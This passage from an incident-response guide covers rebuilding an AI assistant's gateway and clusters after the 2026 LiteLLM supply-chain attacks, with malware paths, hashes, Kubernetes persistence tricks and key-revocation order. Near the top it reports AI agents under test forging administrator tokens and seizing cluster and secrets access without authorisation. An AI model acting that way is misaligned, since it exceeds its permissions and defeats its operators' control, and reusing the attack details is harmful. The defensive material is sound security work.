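The logs were also confusing, with thousands of lines of incoherent text. The agents repeated steps that had already worked and followed skilled attacks with pointless commands. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, argues in a piece for the training organisation SANS that rebuilding from known-good images is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. That is a sound rule for machines, but a rebuild cannot show which keys an attacker has copied or which data they have read, so Hugging Face also needed the reconstruction.

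Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the successful response to replacing credentials on a large scale, reconstructing the timeline with AI, and "immutable infrastructure". In such a system, staff make every change, even a routine update, by putting in a new server or container instead of modifying the running one. They are therefore practised at rebuilding, and any unexpected change to a program file stands out.

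*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical report, describes an incomplete cleanup of OpenAI's own systems. After an outage on 4 July exposed unauthorised activity by agents under test, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths. Testing resumed on 7 July, but material for a signing key and code for forging tokens remained in storage that anyone in that environment could read. On 19 July a different model found them, created a new administrator token, and then gained administrator rights over an OpenAI cluster. It also obtained tokens for the company's secrets manager, cloud accounts and software build system.

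### Clean or rebuild: a worked threshold

Cleaning means finding the attacker's changes and removing them from a system that stays in use. Rebuilding replaces the system, so the team doesn't have to find every change. Rebuilding usually takes longer, and whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how likely cleaning is to miss a change and how much harm a missed change would do.

Suppose rebuilding the assistant's containers and hosts takes 40 hours more than cleaning them. A missed foothold would cost 1,000 hours in a second investigation, another round of key replacement and lost service. If *p* is the chance that cleaning misses one, the expected cost of the miss is 1,000 × *p* hours. Rebuilding is cheaper when that exceeds 40 hours:

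*p* > 40 / 1,000 = 4%

At a 1% chance, the expected loss from cleaning is 10 hours, and the team saves time on average by not rebuilding. At 10%, the expected loss is 100 hours, so the team should rebuild. Practice lowers the threshold for rebuilding, which falls to 0.4% if staff can replace everything with 4 extra hours of work.

The team should count only the risk that rebuilding removes, and rebuilding doesn't fix poisoned volumes or stolen keys. If it would cut the chance that the attacker still has a foothold from 6% to 3%, it saves an expected 30 hours but takes 40. The team would do better to spend that time on the volumes and keys.

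The risk also grows with the number of machines. If ten machines each have an independent 1% chance of still containing an attacker's foothold, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. A team that judged each machine separately might clean all ten instead of rebuilding them, even if rebuilding the whole group took only 40 extra hours.

The chance of missing a foothold is the hardest number to estimate. Organisations learn about the footholds they missed only when somebody uses them, so there is no reliable failure rate to start from. A search that finds nothing can still leave considerable risk. Suppose 200 of 1,000 similar systems contain a foothold, and a search detects four out of five. It finds 160 and misses 40, so 40 of the 840 systems that look clean are still compromised. That is 4.8%, just above the threshold. If only 100 of the 1,000 contained a foothold, the figure would be 2.2%,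 and cleaning would be the cheaper choice. The decision can therefore depend on an initial estimate of how many systems contain a foothold, which nobody can check.

The detection rate is also a guess, and it falls sharply once an attacker has full control of a host, because they can alter the logs and the tools used to search it. Finding and removing one foothold should usually raise the team's estimate of the chance that others remain, because an attacker who left one way back in may well have left a second, as the attackers at the LiteLLM gateway did.

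An estimate this uncertain is mainly useful for ruling choices out. If every plausible figure is above 4%, the team can start rebuilding without refining the estimate. If the range is 1% to 15%, further investigation could show whether to clean or rebuild, but spending 30 hours on it would use up most of the 40 hours that cleaning might save. The team can avoid most of these calculations by rebuilding, by default, any system where the attacker ran code or held administrator rights. Hugging Face went further and included doubtful cases.

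### When patching alone is defensible

Logs can show that nobody used the flaw only if they cover the whole time the vulnerable version was running, including any time before the flaw became public. They must also record the kind of request that would exploit it and be stored where an attacker on the vulnerable machine could not edit them.

Suppose the assistant's gateway had LiteLLM's flaw in its two test addresses, but only a dozen employees could reach it over the internal network. A separate log server shows no request to either address since the company installed that version, and the provider's bill shows no unexplained use. The chance of a break-in through that flaw is then probably well below 4%, and the team can reasonably install the update and keep the host, the volumes and the keys. If the gateway was open to the internet and a week of logs is missing, installing the update isn't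 enough.

Some flaws let an attacker read files or settings without changing anything. If the logs suggest that an attacker used one, rebuilding the machine may be unnecessary, but the team still has to replace every key the attacker could have read. If the team only patches, it should keep the logs and a snapshot from before the update. It would need them to investigate again if an unexplained charge appeared on the provider's bill two months later, because the old container would be gone by then.

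## Rebuilding containers and hosts from clean images

Once the team has copied the evidence and decided to rebuild, it needs known-good images, which are images that match a reference the attacker could not reach. An attacker can tamper with an image through the source code, a package that the build downloads, the build machine, or the registry (where hosts download images from). A team that checks only the registry may redeploy an image that has contained the attacker's program since it was built. In March 2026, attackers used a downloaded package to reach users of LiteLLM, the open-source AI gateway.

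### The LiteLLM packages of 24 March 2026

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that searches images for known flaws, which the LiteLLM project ran as part of its builds. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, an attacker stole an access token from the Trivy project in late February, and the maintainers replaced their credentials incompletely. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to repoint 76 of the 77 release tags of Trivy's plug-in for automated builds. Any build that used one of the repointed tags ran a program that stole keys, then ran the normal scan, so the output looked right.

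Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the compromise of the Trivy scanner reached LiteLLM. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the build did not specify which version of Trivy to use. The compromised scanner could therefore read the token for PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

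The attackers used that token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, bypassing the project's build system. Its malicious code was in `proxy_server.py` and ran when someone started the gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later and added `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files in its package folder every time it starts and can run code from them. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) explains that starting Python for any purpose was therefore enough to trigger the malicious code, even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

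The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and cloud and Kubernetes credentials. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. It also installed a background service, labelled "System Telemetry Service", that checked the attackers' server every 50 minutes for another program to run.

In Kubernetes, the malware looked for a service account token, the credential a cluster gives a Pod. If the token's rights allowed it, the malware read every secret in the cluster and started a Pod on each host, with the host's disk attached to the Pod. That Pod installed the same background service on the host. Trend Micro found the code for this but no confirmed case of the malware spreading through a cluster.

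A bug exposed the attack within about an hour. The startup file launched another Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed this while testing a plug-in for a code editor. The plug-in depended on LiteLLM, so LiteLLM was installed without McMahon choosing it. Several frameworks for building agents also depend on LiteLLM, so the company in the running example would have to search its agent's image as well as its gateway's.

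Accounts of the exposure time differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads, and estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. A team should use that longer window, because checking a few more hours of build logs takes little extra work.

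### Why uninstalling or downgrading was not enough

Installing version 1.82.6 over a malicious one replaced LiteLLM's files but didn't remove what the malware had put elsewhere. Uninstalling LiteLLM didn't remove it either. StepSecurity found that version 1.82.8 listed the startup file among the package's files, so pip, Python's installer, would probably have deleted that file along with the package.

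| Leftover | Where to look | Does uninstalling delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered `proxy_server.py` | LiteLLM's package folder | Yes |
| `litellm_init.pth` (1.82.8 only) | Python's `site-packages` folder | Probably |
| Saved copy of the malicious package | pip and uv caches, the company's package mirror | No |
| Background service | `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py` and `~/.config/systemd/user/sysmon.service` | No |
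| Program fetched later, and the record of it | `/tmp/pglog` and `/tmp/.pg_state` | No |
| Pods named `node-setup-*` | The cluster's `kube-system` namespace | No |
| Background service on other hosts | The same paths under `/root` on each host | No |

An installer can reuse the saved copies after PyPI has removed the originals. Integrity360, a security company, advised users to delete and recreate their Python environments, empty the caches, and rebuild their build machines from clean base images. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also recommends that a company review its recent software releases if an affected machine held publishing credentials, because the attackers had reached LiteLLM through such credentials.

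A machine running the background service could look healthy. When Trend Micro examined the attackers' server, it was returning a YouTube address, which the service treated as an instruction to do nothing. The attackers could have changed that response at any time. The service contacted the server only every 50 minutes, so monitoring a host's traffic for 30 minutes would have had a 60% chance of catching a request.

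Even checking the version can be risky. LiteLLM and Integrity360 both suggest the command `pip show litellm`, but pip is a Python program, so running it in an environment with 1.82.8 starts the malware. Searching for the startup file with an ordinary system tool avoids this. Integrity360 published these SHA-256 hashes, which identify exact copies of the malicious files:

| File | SHA-256 |
|---|---|
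| Package 1.82.7 | `8395c3268d5c5dbae1c7c6d4bb3c318c752ba4608cfcd90eb97ffb94a910eac2` |
| Package 1.82.8 | `d2a0d5f564628773b6af7b9c11f6b86531a875bd2d186d7081ab62748a800ebb` |
| `litellm_init.pth` | `71e35aef03099cd1f2d6446734273025a163597de93912df321ef118bf135238` |
| `proxy_server.py` | `a0d229be8efcb2f9135e2ad55ba275b76ddcfeb55fa4370e0a522a5bdee0120b` |

A match confirms the malware. The absence of a match proves little, since changing one character of a file changes its hash.

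### Why the official Docker image escaped

The project's official Docker image did not contain the malware because its build uses a list of fixed dependency versions and does not install LiteLLM from PyPI. But Dholakia and Jaff acknowledge that the exposed environment also held the credentials for publishing images, so the attackers could probably have replaced the image too. Fixed dependency versions would not have protected users from a replaced image. Trend Micro reports that the same attackers pushed two malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub, the main public registry, and that copies spread to other companies' mirrors.

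LiteLLM then audited its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. For each release, it computed the hash, searched for the known malicious files, and compared the contents with the matching source revision. It lists 20 PyPI packages and 20 Docker images as clean, with the start of each hash. The security firm Veria Labs independently reviewed the last 20 versions, which makes the result more credible than an audit by the compromised project alone.

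"Clean" here means free of the attackers' code, but a clean package can still have other flaws. LiteLLM later reported a flaw in how the gateway checked keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, which affects eight of the 20 packages on the clean list. Version 1.82.6 was a sensible choice for a rebuild in late March, but a team rebuilding now should use a current release and verify it.

### What tags, digests, signatures and build records prove

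Anyone who can write to the registry can usually move a tag to a different image. In the post *Breached in 86 seconds* (2026), Microsoft researchers Sharma and Sedai describe attackers altering a model file and uploading it under its existing tag with a legitimate signature. The deployment system then installed it as usual. Some registries can lock tags. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia reports that LiteLLM locked its tags on Docker Hub after the March attack but was still only planning to do so on GitHub's registry.

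A digest avoids the problem of moved tags, but it doesn't show whether the image was safe when someone recorded the digest. Package hashes have the same limit. StepSecurity found that the malicious startup file had a valid hash in the package's inventory because the attackers had written the inventory.

A signature ties an image's digest to whoever holds the signing key. Cosign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore, can sign images with a stored key. It also supports keyless signing, in which Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for the identity of a person or an automated build and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who can run the build still gets a valid signature.

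Build provenance is a signed record of how an image was built, including the source revision and the build system. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how hard this record is to forge. At its third build level, the steps that compile the software cannot access the key that signs the record.

A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source and dependencies and get exactly the same bytes. If the team rebuilds an image and its digest matches the published one, the original build machine added nothing to it. Only this check can expose a tampered build machine without relying on that machine's records. Reproducible builds take preparation, because timestamps alone make most images differ from one build to the next.

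| Check | What a pass shows | What it misses if the attacker controlled the build |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | The registry currently gives this image that name | Any malicious code |
| Digest | The image is identical to the one on record | Code that was already in the image on record |
| Signature | The holder of the key or identity signed this image | A malicious image that the build system signed automatically |
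| Build provenance | Which source and build system produced the image, if the record is genuine | Malicious source or packages, and forged records if the attacker reached the signing key |
| Reproducible build | An independent machine produced the same image | Malicious source, packages or compilers that both builds used |

Which checks help depends on how the attackers published the malicious release. In March they uploaded packages directly, so those packages would have lacked a signature or provenance record from the normal build. PyPI notes that such records let users detect a release that did not come through the usual process. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for these records only after the attack, so users in March had none to check. LiteLLM acknowledges that in October 2026, by contrast, the project's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0.

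The company can get most of the benefit for its own images by building each one on a new machine from a reviewed revision and recording its digest. A second build on a separate machine is worthwhile for the gateway, which holds the most valuable keys. If the two digests differ, the team compares the files before suspecting an attack.

### A rebuild of the assistant's gateway

Suppose the company built its gateway image at 11:30 UTC on 24 March, using an instruction that installed LiteLLM without specifying a version. The image contains version 1.82.8, and the team is rebuilding it on 27 March. The commands below are outlines, and the team fills in the values in angle brackets.

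1. Choose the source revision. The malware could have stolen credentials for the code repository, so the team distrusts everything added there since 24 March. Its deployment log, which it keeps on a separate system, identifies the revision in use on 17 March. After `git checkout <revision hash>`, the command `git rev-parse HEAD` should print that same hash. A branch name or tag won't do, because someone with stolen credentials could have moved it. The team reads through the later changes and adds back only the ones it needs, including security fixes.

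2. Prepare a build machine that the attacker never reached. The team creates a new virtual machine from the cloud provider's standard image, using an account whose credentials were never on an affected machine. `docker image ls` should list nothing, and `docker system df` should show an empty build cache. The machine must not connect to the old shared cache.

3. Pin every download. In the Dockerfile, the recipe for the image, the team names the base image by digest. It sets LiteLLM to 1.82.6 and runs `pip-compile --generate-hashes` to produce a lock file, a list of exact package versions with their hashes. One of the hashes for LiteLLM should begin with `164a3ef3e19f309e`, as on the project's clean list. The Dockerfile then installs packages with `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt`, which should stop with an error if any file differs.

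4. Build without saved layers. The command is `docker build --no-cache --pull -t gateway:rebuild .`, and the log should mark no step as "CACHED". If the build downloads packages through a company mirror, the team first deletes 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 from it.

5. Inspect the image without running it. `docker create --name check gateway:rebuild` makes a container but doesn't start it, and `docker export check | tar -t` lists its files. The list should include a folder named `litellm-1.82.6.dist-info` and no file named `litellm_init.pth`. Other `.pth` files may be harmless, so the team compares them with the list from a known-good image.

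6. Store the image and record its digest. The team uploads the image to a new registry location with new credentials. `docker push` should finish by printing a digest such as `sha256:4be1…`. The team records it somewhere outside both the registry and the cluster.

7. Deploy by digest. In the Kubernetes deployment file, the image line becomes `image: <registry>/gateway@sha256:4be1…`, with the digest in full. After `kubectl apply`, the gateway should start on a new host. If the registry doesn't have that exact image, the Pod should fail to start instead of falling back to another.

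8. Confirm what is running. In the output of `kubectl get pods -o yaml`, the `imageID` of every gateway container should show the recorded digest. An image built for several processor types has an overall digest and one for each type, so the team should record them all. It should also compare the containers in each Pod with the deployment file, since an extra container would have its own digest. The host supplies this information, so the check is reliable only on a host the team trusts.

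If the team had created the lock file at 11:30 on 24 March, it would have pinned the malicious package, and every later build would have reinstalled it. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common shortcut for making lock files, records versions without hashes. Build tools such as scanners need pinning too, as LiteLLM's experience with Trivy showed.

PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in, say, the last three days. This would have excluded both malicious versions, because PyPI quarantined them within hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so the team needs a way to let those through.

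A correct digest doesn't cover software that a container downloads after it starts. Sharma and Sedai report that Pods running AI software install packages this way thousands of times a day. In an attack they reconstructed, credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a Pod that ran a model. The team should move these installations into the image build and block the running container from reaching package indexes.

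The team needs to rebuild the other containers the same way. If the company switched to the official LiteLLM image, it would check the image's signature with `cosign verify` instead of following steps 1 to 5, then deploy the digest it had checked. The key on LiteLLM's March page doesn't work for current releases, because the project replaced it on 23 October and moved to keyless signing in November. In the refund model's container, the team should also pin the scripts that load the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model repository can include code that runs during loading.

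### What can bring a foothold back

The rebuilt gateway still needs its database, but a re-attached volume can contain code as well as data. If the old volume held a Python package folder or a user's home folder, re-attaching it could put the malicious startup file back into a clean container. The team should attach the old volume read-only to an isolated machine and search it with `find <folder> -name '*.pth'`, which should print nothing if the volume is supposed to hold only data. The team then copies the expected data to a new volume. For PostgreSQL, it can export the records and load them into a new database. The export can also include functions and triggers, which are code that the database runs, and these should match the versions in the company's source code.

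Malicious configuration can compromise a rebuilt system even if its program files are clean. A ConfigMap might set an environment variable that makes Linux load an extra library into every program, or send the gateway's requests through an attacker's server. The team should restore these settings from the reviewed revision, not from the old cluster. After it applies them, `kubectl diff -f <folder>` should print nothing. This command compares only the objects described in the company's files, so the team also has to list the objects in the cluster and look for any that aren't in those files.

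Kubernetes can use an admission hook to send each new object to a separate program for approval, and a "mutating" hook can change the object before the cluster creates it. An attacker's hook could add a container to every new Pod, or substitute another image, without changing the company's deployment file. `kubectl get mutatingwebhookconfigurations` should list only hooks that the team can trace to software it installed. Legitimate security and networking tools also use mutating hooks, so the list will rarely be empty.

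CronJobs, which run at set times, and DaemonSets, which run a copy of a Pod on every suitable host, can also restart an attacker's program. The team should compare the cluster's CronJobs and DaemonSets with its source code. Datadog describes an earlier script from the TeamPCP campaign that used a DaemonSet to install a backdoor on Kubernetes hosts outside Iran and wipe those inside it. If such a DaemonSet remains, Kubernetes will start its Pod on each replacement host soon after the host joins. Kubernetes also replaces the Pod if it is deleted, so the team has to delete the DaemonSet itself before adding new hosts.

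Service accounts give Pods their rights within the cluster. An attacker with enough access could create an account, or give an existing one administrator rights, and then use it to change the new containers. The team should check the output of `kubectl get clusterrolebindings -o wide` for unexplained administrators, and also check rights within each namespace. The gateway has no obvious need to control the cluster, so its Pod can run without a service account token. The team sets `automountServiceAccountToken: false` and confirms that the new container has no token file.

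Some footholds are on the host itself and survive deleting Pods through the cluster. Kubernetes hosts can start "static Pods" from files in a local folder, and anyone who can write to that folder can add one. The cluster shows a copy of each static Pod, but deleting the copy leaves the real one running. The attacker may also have altered the host's stored images or the software that runs its containers. Cleaning up these changes by hand is unreliable, so the team should replace any host the attacker could have changed.

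### When to replace hosts or the whole cluster

Whether the team needs to replace the host depends on what the compromised container could do to it. If the container ran without special privileges, had no access to host folders or the Docker socket, and shows no sign of an escape, the team can usually keep the host. A privileged container has nearly all the powers of the host's administrator, so malware inside it can change the host without exploiting another flaw. The team should replace that host even if a search finds no sign of compromise.

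Sharma and Sedai found that machines with graphics processors often run privileged containers because of how the hardware works, so breaking into a container frequently gives access to the machine. In the company assistant, the team should therefore plan to replace the refund model's host unless it can show that the intruder did not reach it. Many model servers can use a graphics processor without being privileged, and often only the containers that install or manage its drivers need privileged access. The team should check which containers on the host have `privileged: true` in their settings, because an intruder confined to an unprivileged model server would find it much harder to reach the host than one in the driver container.

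Replacing these machines can be slow because spares are expensive and sometimes unavailable. The company could send refund questions to the commercial model for a few days, if its rules on customer data allow it, which is safer than running a clean container on a host that may still be compromised. On hardware the company owns, a new disk doesn't remove changes to firmware, the software built into the machine and its processor cards. The team can reinstall the manufacturer's firmware, and should consider replacing the hardware if it suspects the attacker was skilled enough to alter firmware.

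The malware found in LiteLLM could turn one compromised Pod into a compromised cluster. According to Upwind, a security company, the malware's `node-setup` Pods had the host's disk attached and ignored all "taints", the marks that keep ordinary Pods off certain hosts. This let them run on machines with graphics processors and, in clusters that an organization manages itself, reach the control plane, the machines that run the cluster. In managed clusters, cloud providers usually prevent customers' Pods from reaching the control plane.

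Whether this could have happened to the assistant depends on what the gateway's old token allowed. To check whether the token's account can create Pods in `kube-system`, the team can run `kubectl auth can-i create pods -n kube-system --as=system:serviceaccount:<namespace>:<account>`. In a standard installation, the command should print "no" for an account with no added rights, and the malware's attempt to create Pods there would have failed. The command checks only the account's current rights, so the team should also check what they were on 24 March. The team then searches the cluster's audit log for Pods named `node-setup-*` and for unusual requests to read secrets. If the log is complete and shows neither, replacing the gateway's host may be enough.

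The team should replace the whole cluster if the attacker had administrator rights over it, ran code on the control plane, or obtained the keys the cluster uses to sign tokens and certificates. An attacker with those powers could have changed any of the objects described above and may have altered the logs. The agents at Hugging Face gained those powers over several clusters.

The team should build the new cluster from the company's reviewed configuration files. Restoring a backup of the old cluster's database would be quicker but would bring back every hook, account and scheduled job that the attacker had added before the backup. The team builds the new cluster beside the old one, on a separate network and with no shared credentials, and starts the containers there by image digest. The old cluster stays isolated until the team has copied the evidence it needs. Nothing in the old cluster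 should be able to reach the new one, because the stolen keys work until the team replaces them.

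## Revoking and replacing keys and tokens

A stolen key still works after a rebuild until the service that issued it stops accepting it. Deleting the key from a file or settings page removes only the company's own copy. LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 began with a key that had been deleted but not revoked.

### The LiteLLM key that nobody revoked

Besides the gateway, LiteLLM's staff ran an experimental tool called the LiteLLM Agent Platform, in which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code on GitHub. Jensen and Wang (2026), LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, trace the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May 2026, somebody committed a configuration file containing the platform's master key to a public repository. Staff soon noticed and overwrote the commit. They also recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked,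 but nobody revoked the master key.

Overwriting a commit removes it from a branch's history, but GitHub can still show it to anyone who has its hash, and Jensen and Wang's own post links to the overwritten commit. Even complete removal would not have helped if someone had already copied the key.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that its agents worked with. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted it to the repositories the agents needed, so it gave owner-level access to every repository in the organisation. GitHub also treated the token as having passed two-factor login, so it did not ask for a second check before sensitive changes.

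According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker added code to temporary branches between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC that day. Automated builds ran the code, which sent out the secrets the builds could read, including GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of both builds. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker also took tokens for several internal systems and searched those systems mainly for model providers' keys.

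The malicious release followed eleven days later.

| 21 October, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm` |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes images to Docker Hub and GitHub's registry |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
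| 12:06 | Machluf, a researcher at Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM removes the affected image tags or points them back to clean images |

The affected tags were `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, so for up to 2 hours 34 minutes, a deployment that pulled the latest image could get malware. The images stayed up 57 minutes longer than the package because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry.

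*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes malware that included a backdoor and a separate program that stole credentials whenever Python started. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads from the cloud security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

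LiteLLM locked its registries and removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. It then assumed the attacker had every key it owned and began revoking all of them. On 23 October it replaced the key it used to sign its images, and it later published the new key's fingerprint (a short hash for checking that a key is genuine). Users needed a way to check the new key because an attacker with owner access could have announced a false one.

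The old key signed the malicious image, version 1.107.0, and that signature remains mathematically valid. A company that still accepts the old key could therefore accept the image. If the company needs an older, legitimate release, it can approve that release by digest and reject everything else signed with the old key.

### Why the hardening after March did not prevent it

In March, a compromised scanner read a long-lived PyPI token in a shared build environment. LiteLLM then rotated its maintainers' accounts and rebuilt its release system. Dholakia lists isolated environments for scans and tests, a separate repository for releases, signed images, locked release tags and Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI gives a named build workflow a short-lived credential for uploads, so the project stores no publishing token.

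These changes closed the route the attackers had used in March. In October the attacker didn't need a publishing token, because an owner of the GitHub organisation could change what the trusted workflow published. Locking tags protected existing versions, but not 1.107.0, which was new, or tags such as `latest`, which are meant to move.

The separate repository's approval rules blocked the attacker's attempt to redirect the release, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off, which was more conspicuous. A release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

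All of these controls depended on the owner account, and an experimental tool outside the release system held a token for that account. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route. Giving the agents a token that could only propose changes in the few repositories they worked on would also have closed it, even with the master key still exposed.

Defang, which deploys customers' software to the cloud, suffered a similar attack on 12 November. In its incident notice, Defang (2026) explains that the attacker acted as a GitHub App the company used for development and testing. The app had more permissions than it needed, and the attacker used it to publish a release whose code ran with production credentials. A recovery team that lists only the keys of production systems would miss an app like this.

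### Listing every secret the attacker could read

The inventory starts with every secret that each compromised container or host could read, whether or not a log shows that anyone read it. The team then checks what each secret gives access to and which further secrets are stored there. At LiteLLM, a master key led to an owner's token, which led to the builds, which led to two engineers' tokens. A search that stopped after one step would have found only the owner's token.

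Malware is a realistic guide to which secrets to look for, since its makers have already considered where secrets are kept. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October malware collected SSH keys, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, build secrets, tokens for AI coding tools, passwords saved in browsers, environment variables and the provider keys in the gateway's database. On cloud machines it also requested the credentials for the machine's own identity, which may not appear in any file.

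For the company assistant, the inventory would include at least these entries:

| Secret | Where to find it | How to end its use |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables and secret files | Deployment files and the saved copy of the container | Revoke each one at the service that issued it |
| Provider keys in the gateway's database | The table of model settings | Revoke them in each provider's console |
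| Gateway master key | The gateway's startup settings | Set a new random key and restart every copy of the gateway |
| Virtual keys issued by the gateway | The gateway's list of keys | Delete them at the gateway and issue new ones |
| Cloud identity of a container or host | The role attached to it in the cloud account | Block sessions that began before the cleanup |
| Code-hosting tokens | Build secrets, agent settings and developers' machines | Revoke them at the code host |
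| Connectors that staff have authorised, such as access to a mailbox | The agent's token store and the identity system's list of permissions | Withdraw each permission at the service that granted it |
| Signing keys for images or identity tokens | The build system and the identity service | Issue a new key and stop trusting the old one |
| A supplier's account that the company trusts | Access policies in the cloud account | Remove the supplier from the policy |

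A company can give a supplier access to its systems without storing a secret for that access. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes attacks through Qubole, a data-processing platform. Between 14 and 26 October, someone used credentials from an Amazon cloud account associated with Qubole to enter customers' accounts, through roles the customers had created to trust it. Customers could not have closed this route by rotating all their own keys.

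Logs can contain keys too. LiteLLM reported in March that one of its filtering features could write users' request headers, including keys in plain text, to spending logs and performance traces, where anyone with access could read them. A team running an affected version therefore has to consider that the attacker may have found keys in those records.

Missing one credential can be enough to allow a second break-in. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the hosting platform Zeabur rotated its credentials after a breach in August but missed its administrator tokens, which had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. In October an attacker used Zeabur's leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts.

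The inventory should also record who can revoke each key, and name a second person who can do it if the first is asleep. With such a record, LiteLLM could have taken its images down sooner.

### Gateways that accepted the example key

Some gateways need a new master key even if no attacker has stolen the old one. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) of Wiz reports that 9.6% of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted the example key `sk-1234` or required no key. Of those 294 gateways, 191 had no key set and would have accepted anything, while the other 103 still used the example from LiteLLM's setup guide, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026).

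The figures come from one scan in February and may not describe gateways today. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but most appeared to be decoys or test systems, so the two scans can't be compared. The sample also covers only gateways that anyone on the internet could reach.

Whoever has the master key can read every provider key stored in the gateway. In Wiz's tests, the master key also gave access to the cloud credentials of the machine running the gateway, although nobody has reported an attacker doing that to a real deployment. If the company's gateway accepted the example key, an attacker's login would look like an administrator's, so the team should assume that someone could have copied the stored keys at any time since the gateway went online.

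A team can change the master key without an upgrade. On 9 September, LiteLLM's setup guide still showed `sk-1234` as the example key, above a warning to replace it, so a hurried team could copy it back in during the rebuild. The rebuilt gateway should reject requests that use `sk-1234` or have no key.

### Revoke at once, replace after the rebuild

In routine maintenance, a team usually creates a new key, switches the application to it and then revokes the old one, which avoids an outage. After a break-in, that order lets the attacker use the old key throughout the changeover. An attacker who still has access to the application can also capture the new key, as the hook in RAGFlow's settings page would have allowed.

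Something like this may have happened at Aqua Security, which maintains the Trivy scanner, before the attack of 19 March. Trend Micro quotes Aqua's finding that its rotation "wasn't atomic" (the changes did not all take effect together) and that attackers may have seen the refreshed tokens.

The team should therefore revoke the old keys straight away and enter new ones only on rebuilt systems. The assistant will be out of service in between, but it probably was already, because the team had cut off its network access.

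Northflank, which hosts customers' applications and databases, was one of at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, according to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) records a security alert at 11:43 UTC on 30 October and a first network fix at 12:02. At 13:40 the company told customers to rotate their environment variables, and at 13:58 to assume that all of them "have been decrypted". The instruction covered secrets attached to single applications, shared groups of secrets and global secrets. By 15:12 several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys.

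In its early notices, Northflank did not explain where to put the replacement credentials. A customer who pasted a new provider key into Northflank's settings at 13:45, while the platform was still investigating, would have been relying on the attacker already being gone. No report shows that an attacker captured a replacement this way. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that Northflank later told customers to revoke the keys at the issuing providers, create replacements, and check usage and billing logs. At the start of November, Northflank had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected.

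After a breach in November, KBY Technologies' *Acquia Security Incident* (2026) likewise advised customers of Acquia, a website hosting platform, to replace credentials at the service that issued them as well as inside Acquia.

### The sequence for the company assistant

The order of revocation matters because an attacker can use some keys to create or read others. If the team revokes a provider key while the attacker still controls the account that issues it, the attacker can create another.

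1. Secure one administrator account at each issuer. The team signs in from a machine the attacker never reached, replaces the password and second login factor, and signs out all other sessions. The account's list of sessions should then show only the new one. Recovery email addresses and phone numbers need checking too.

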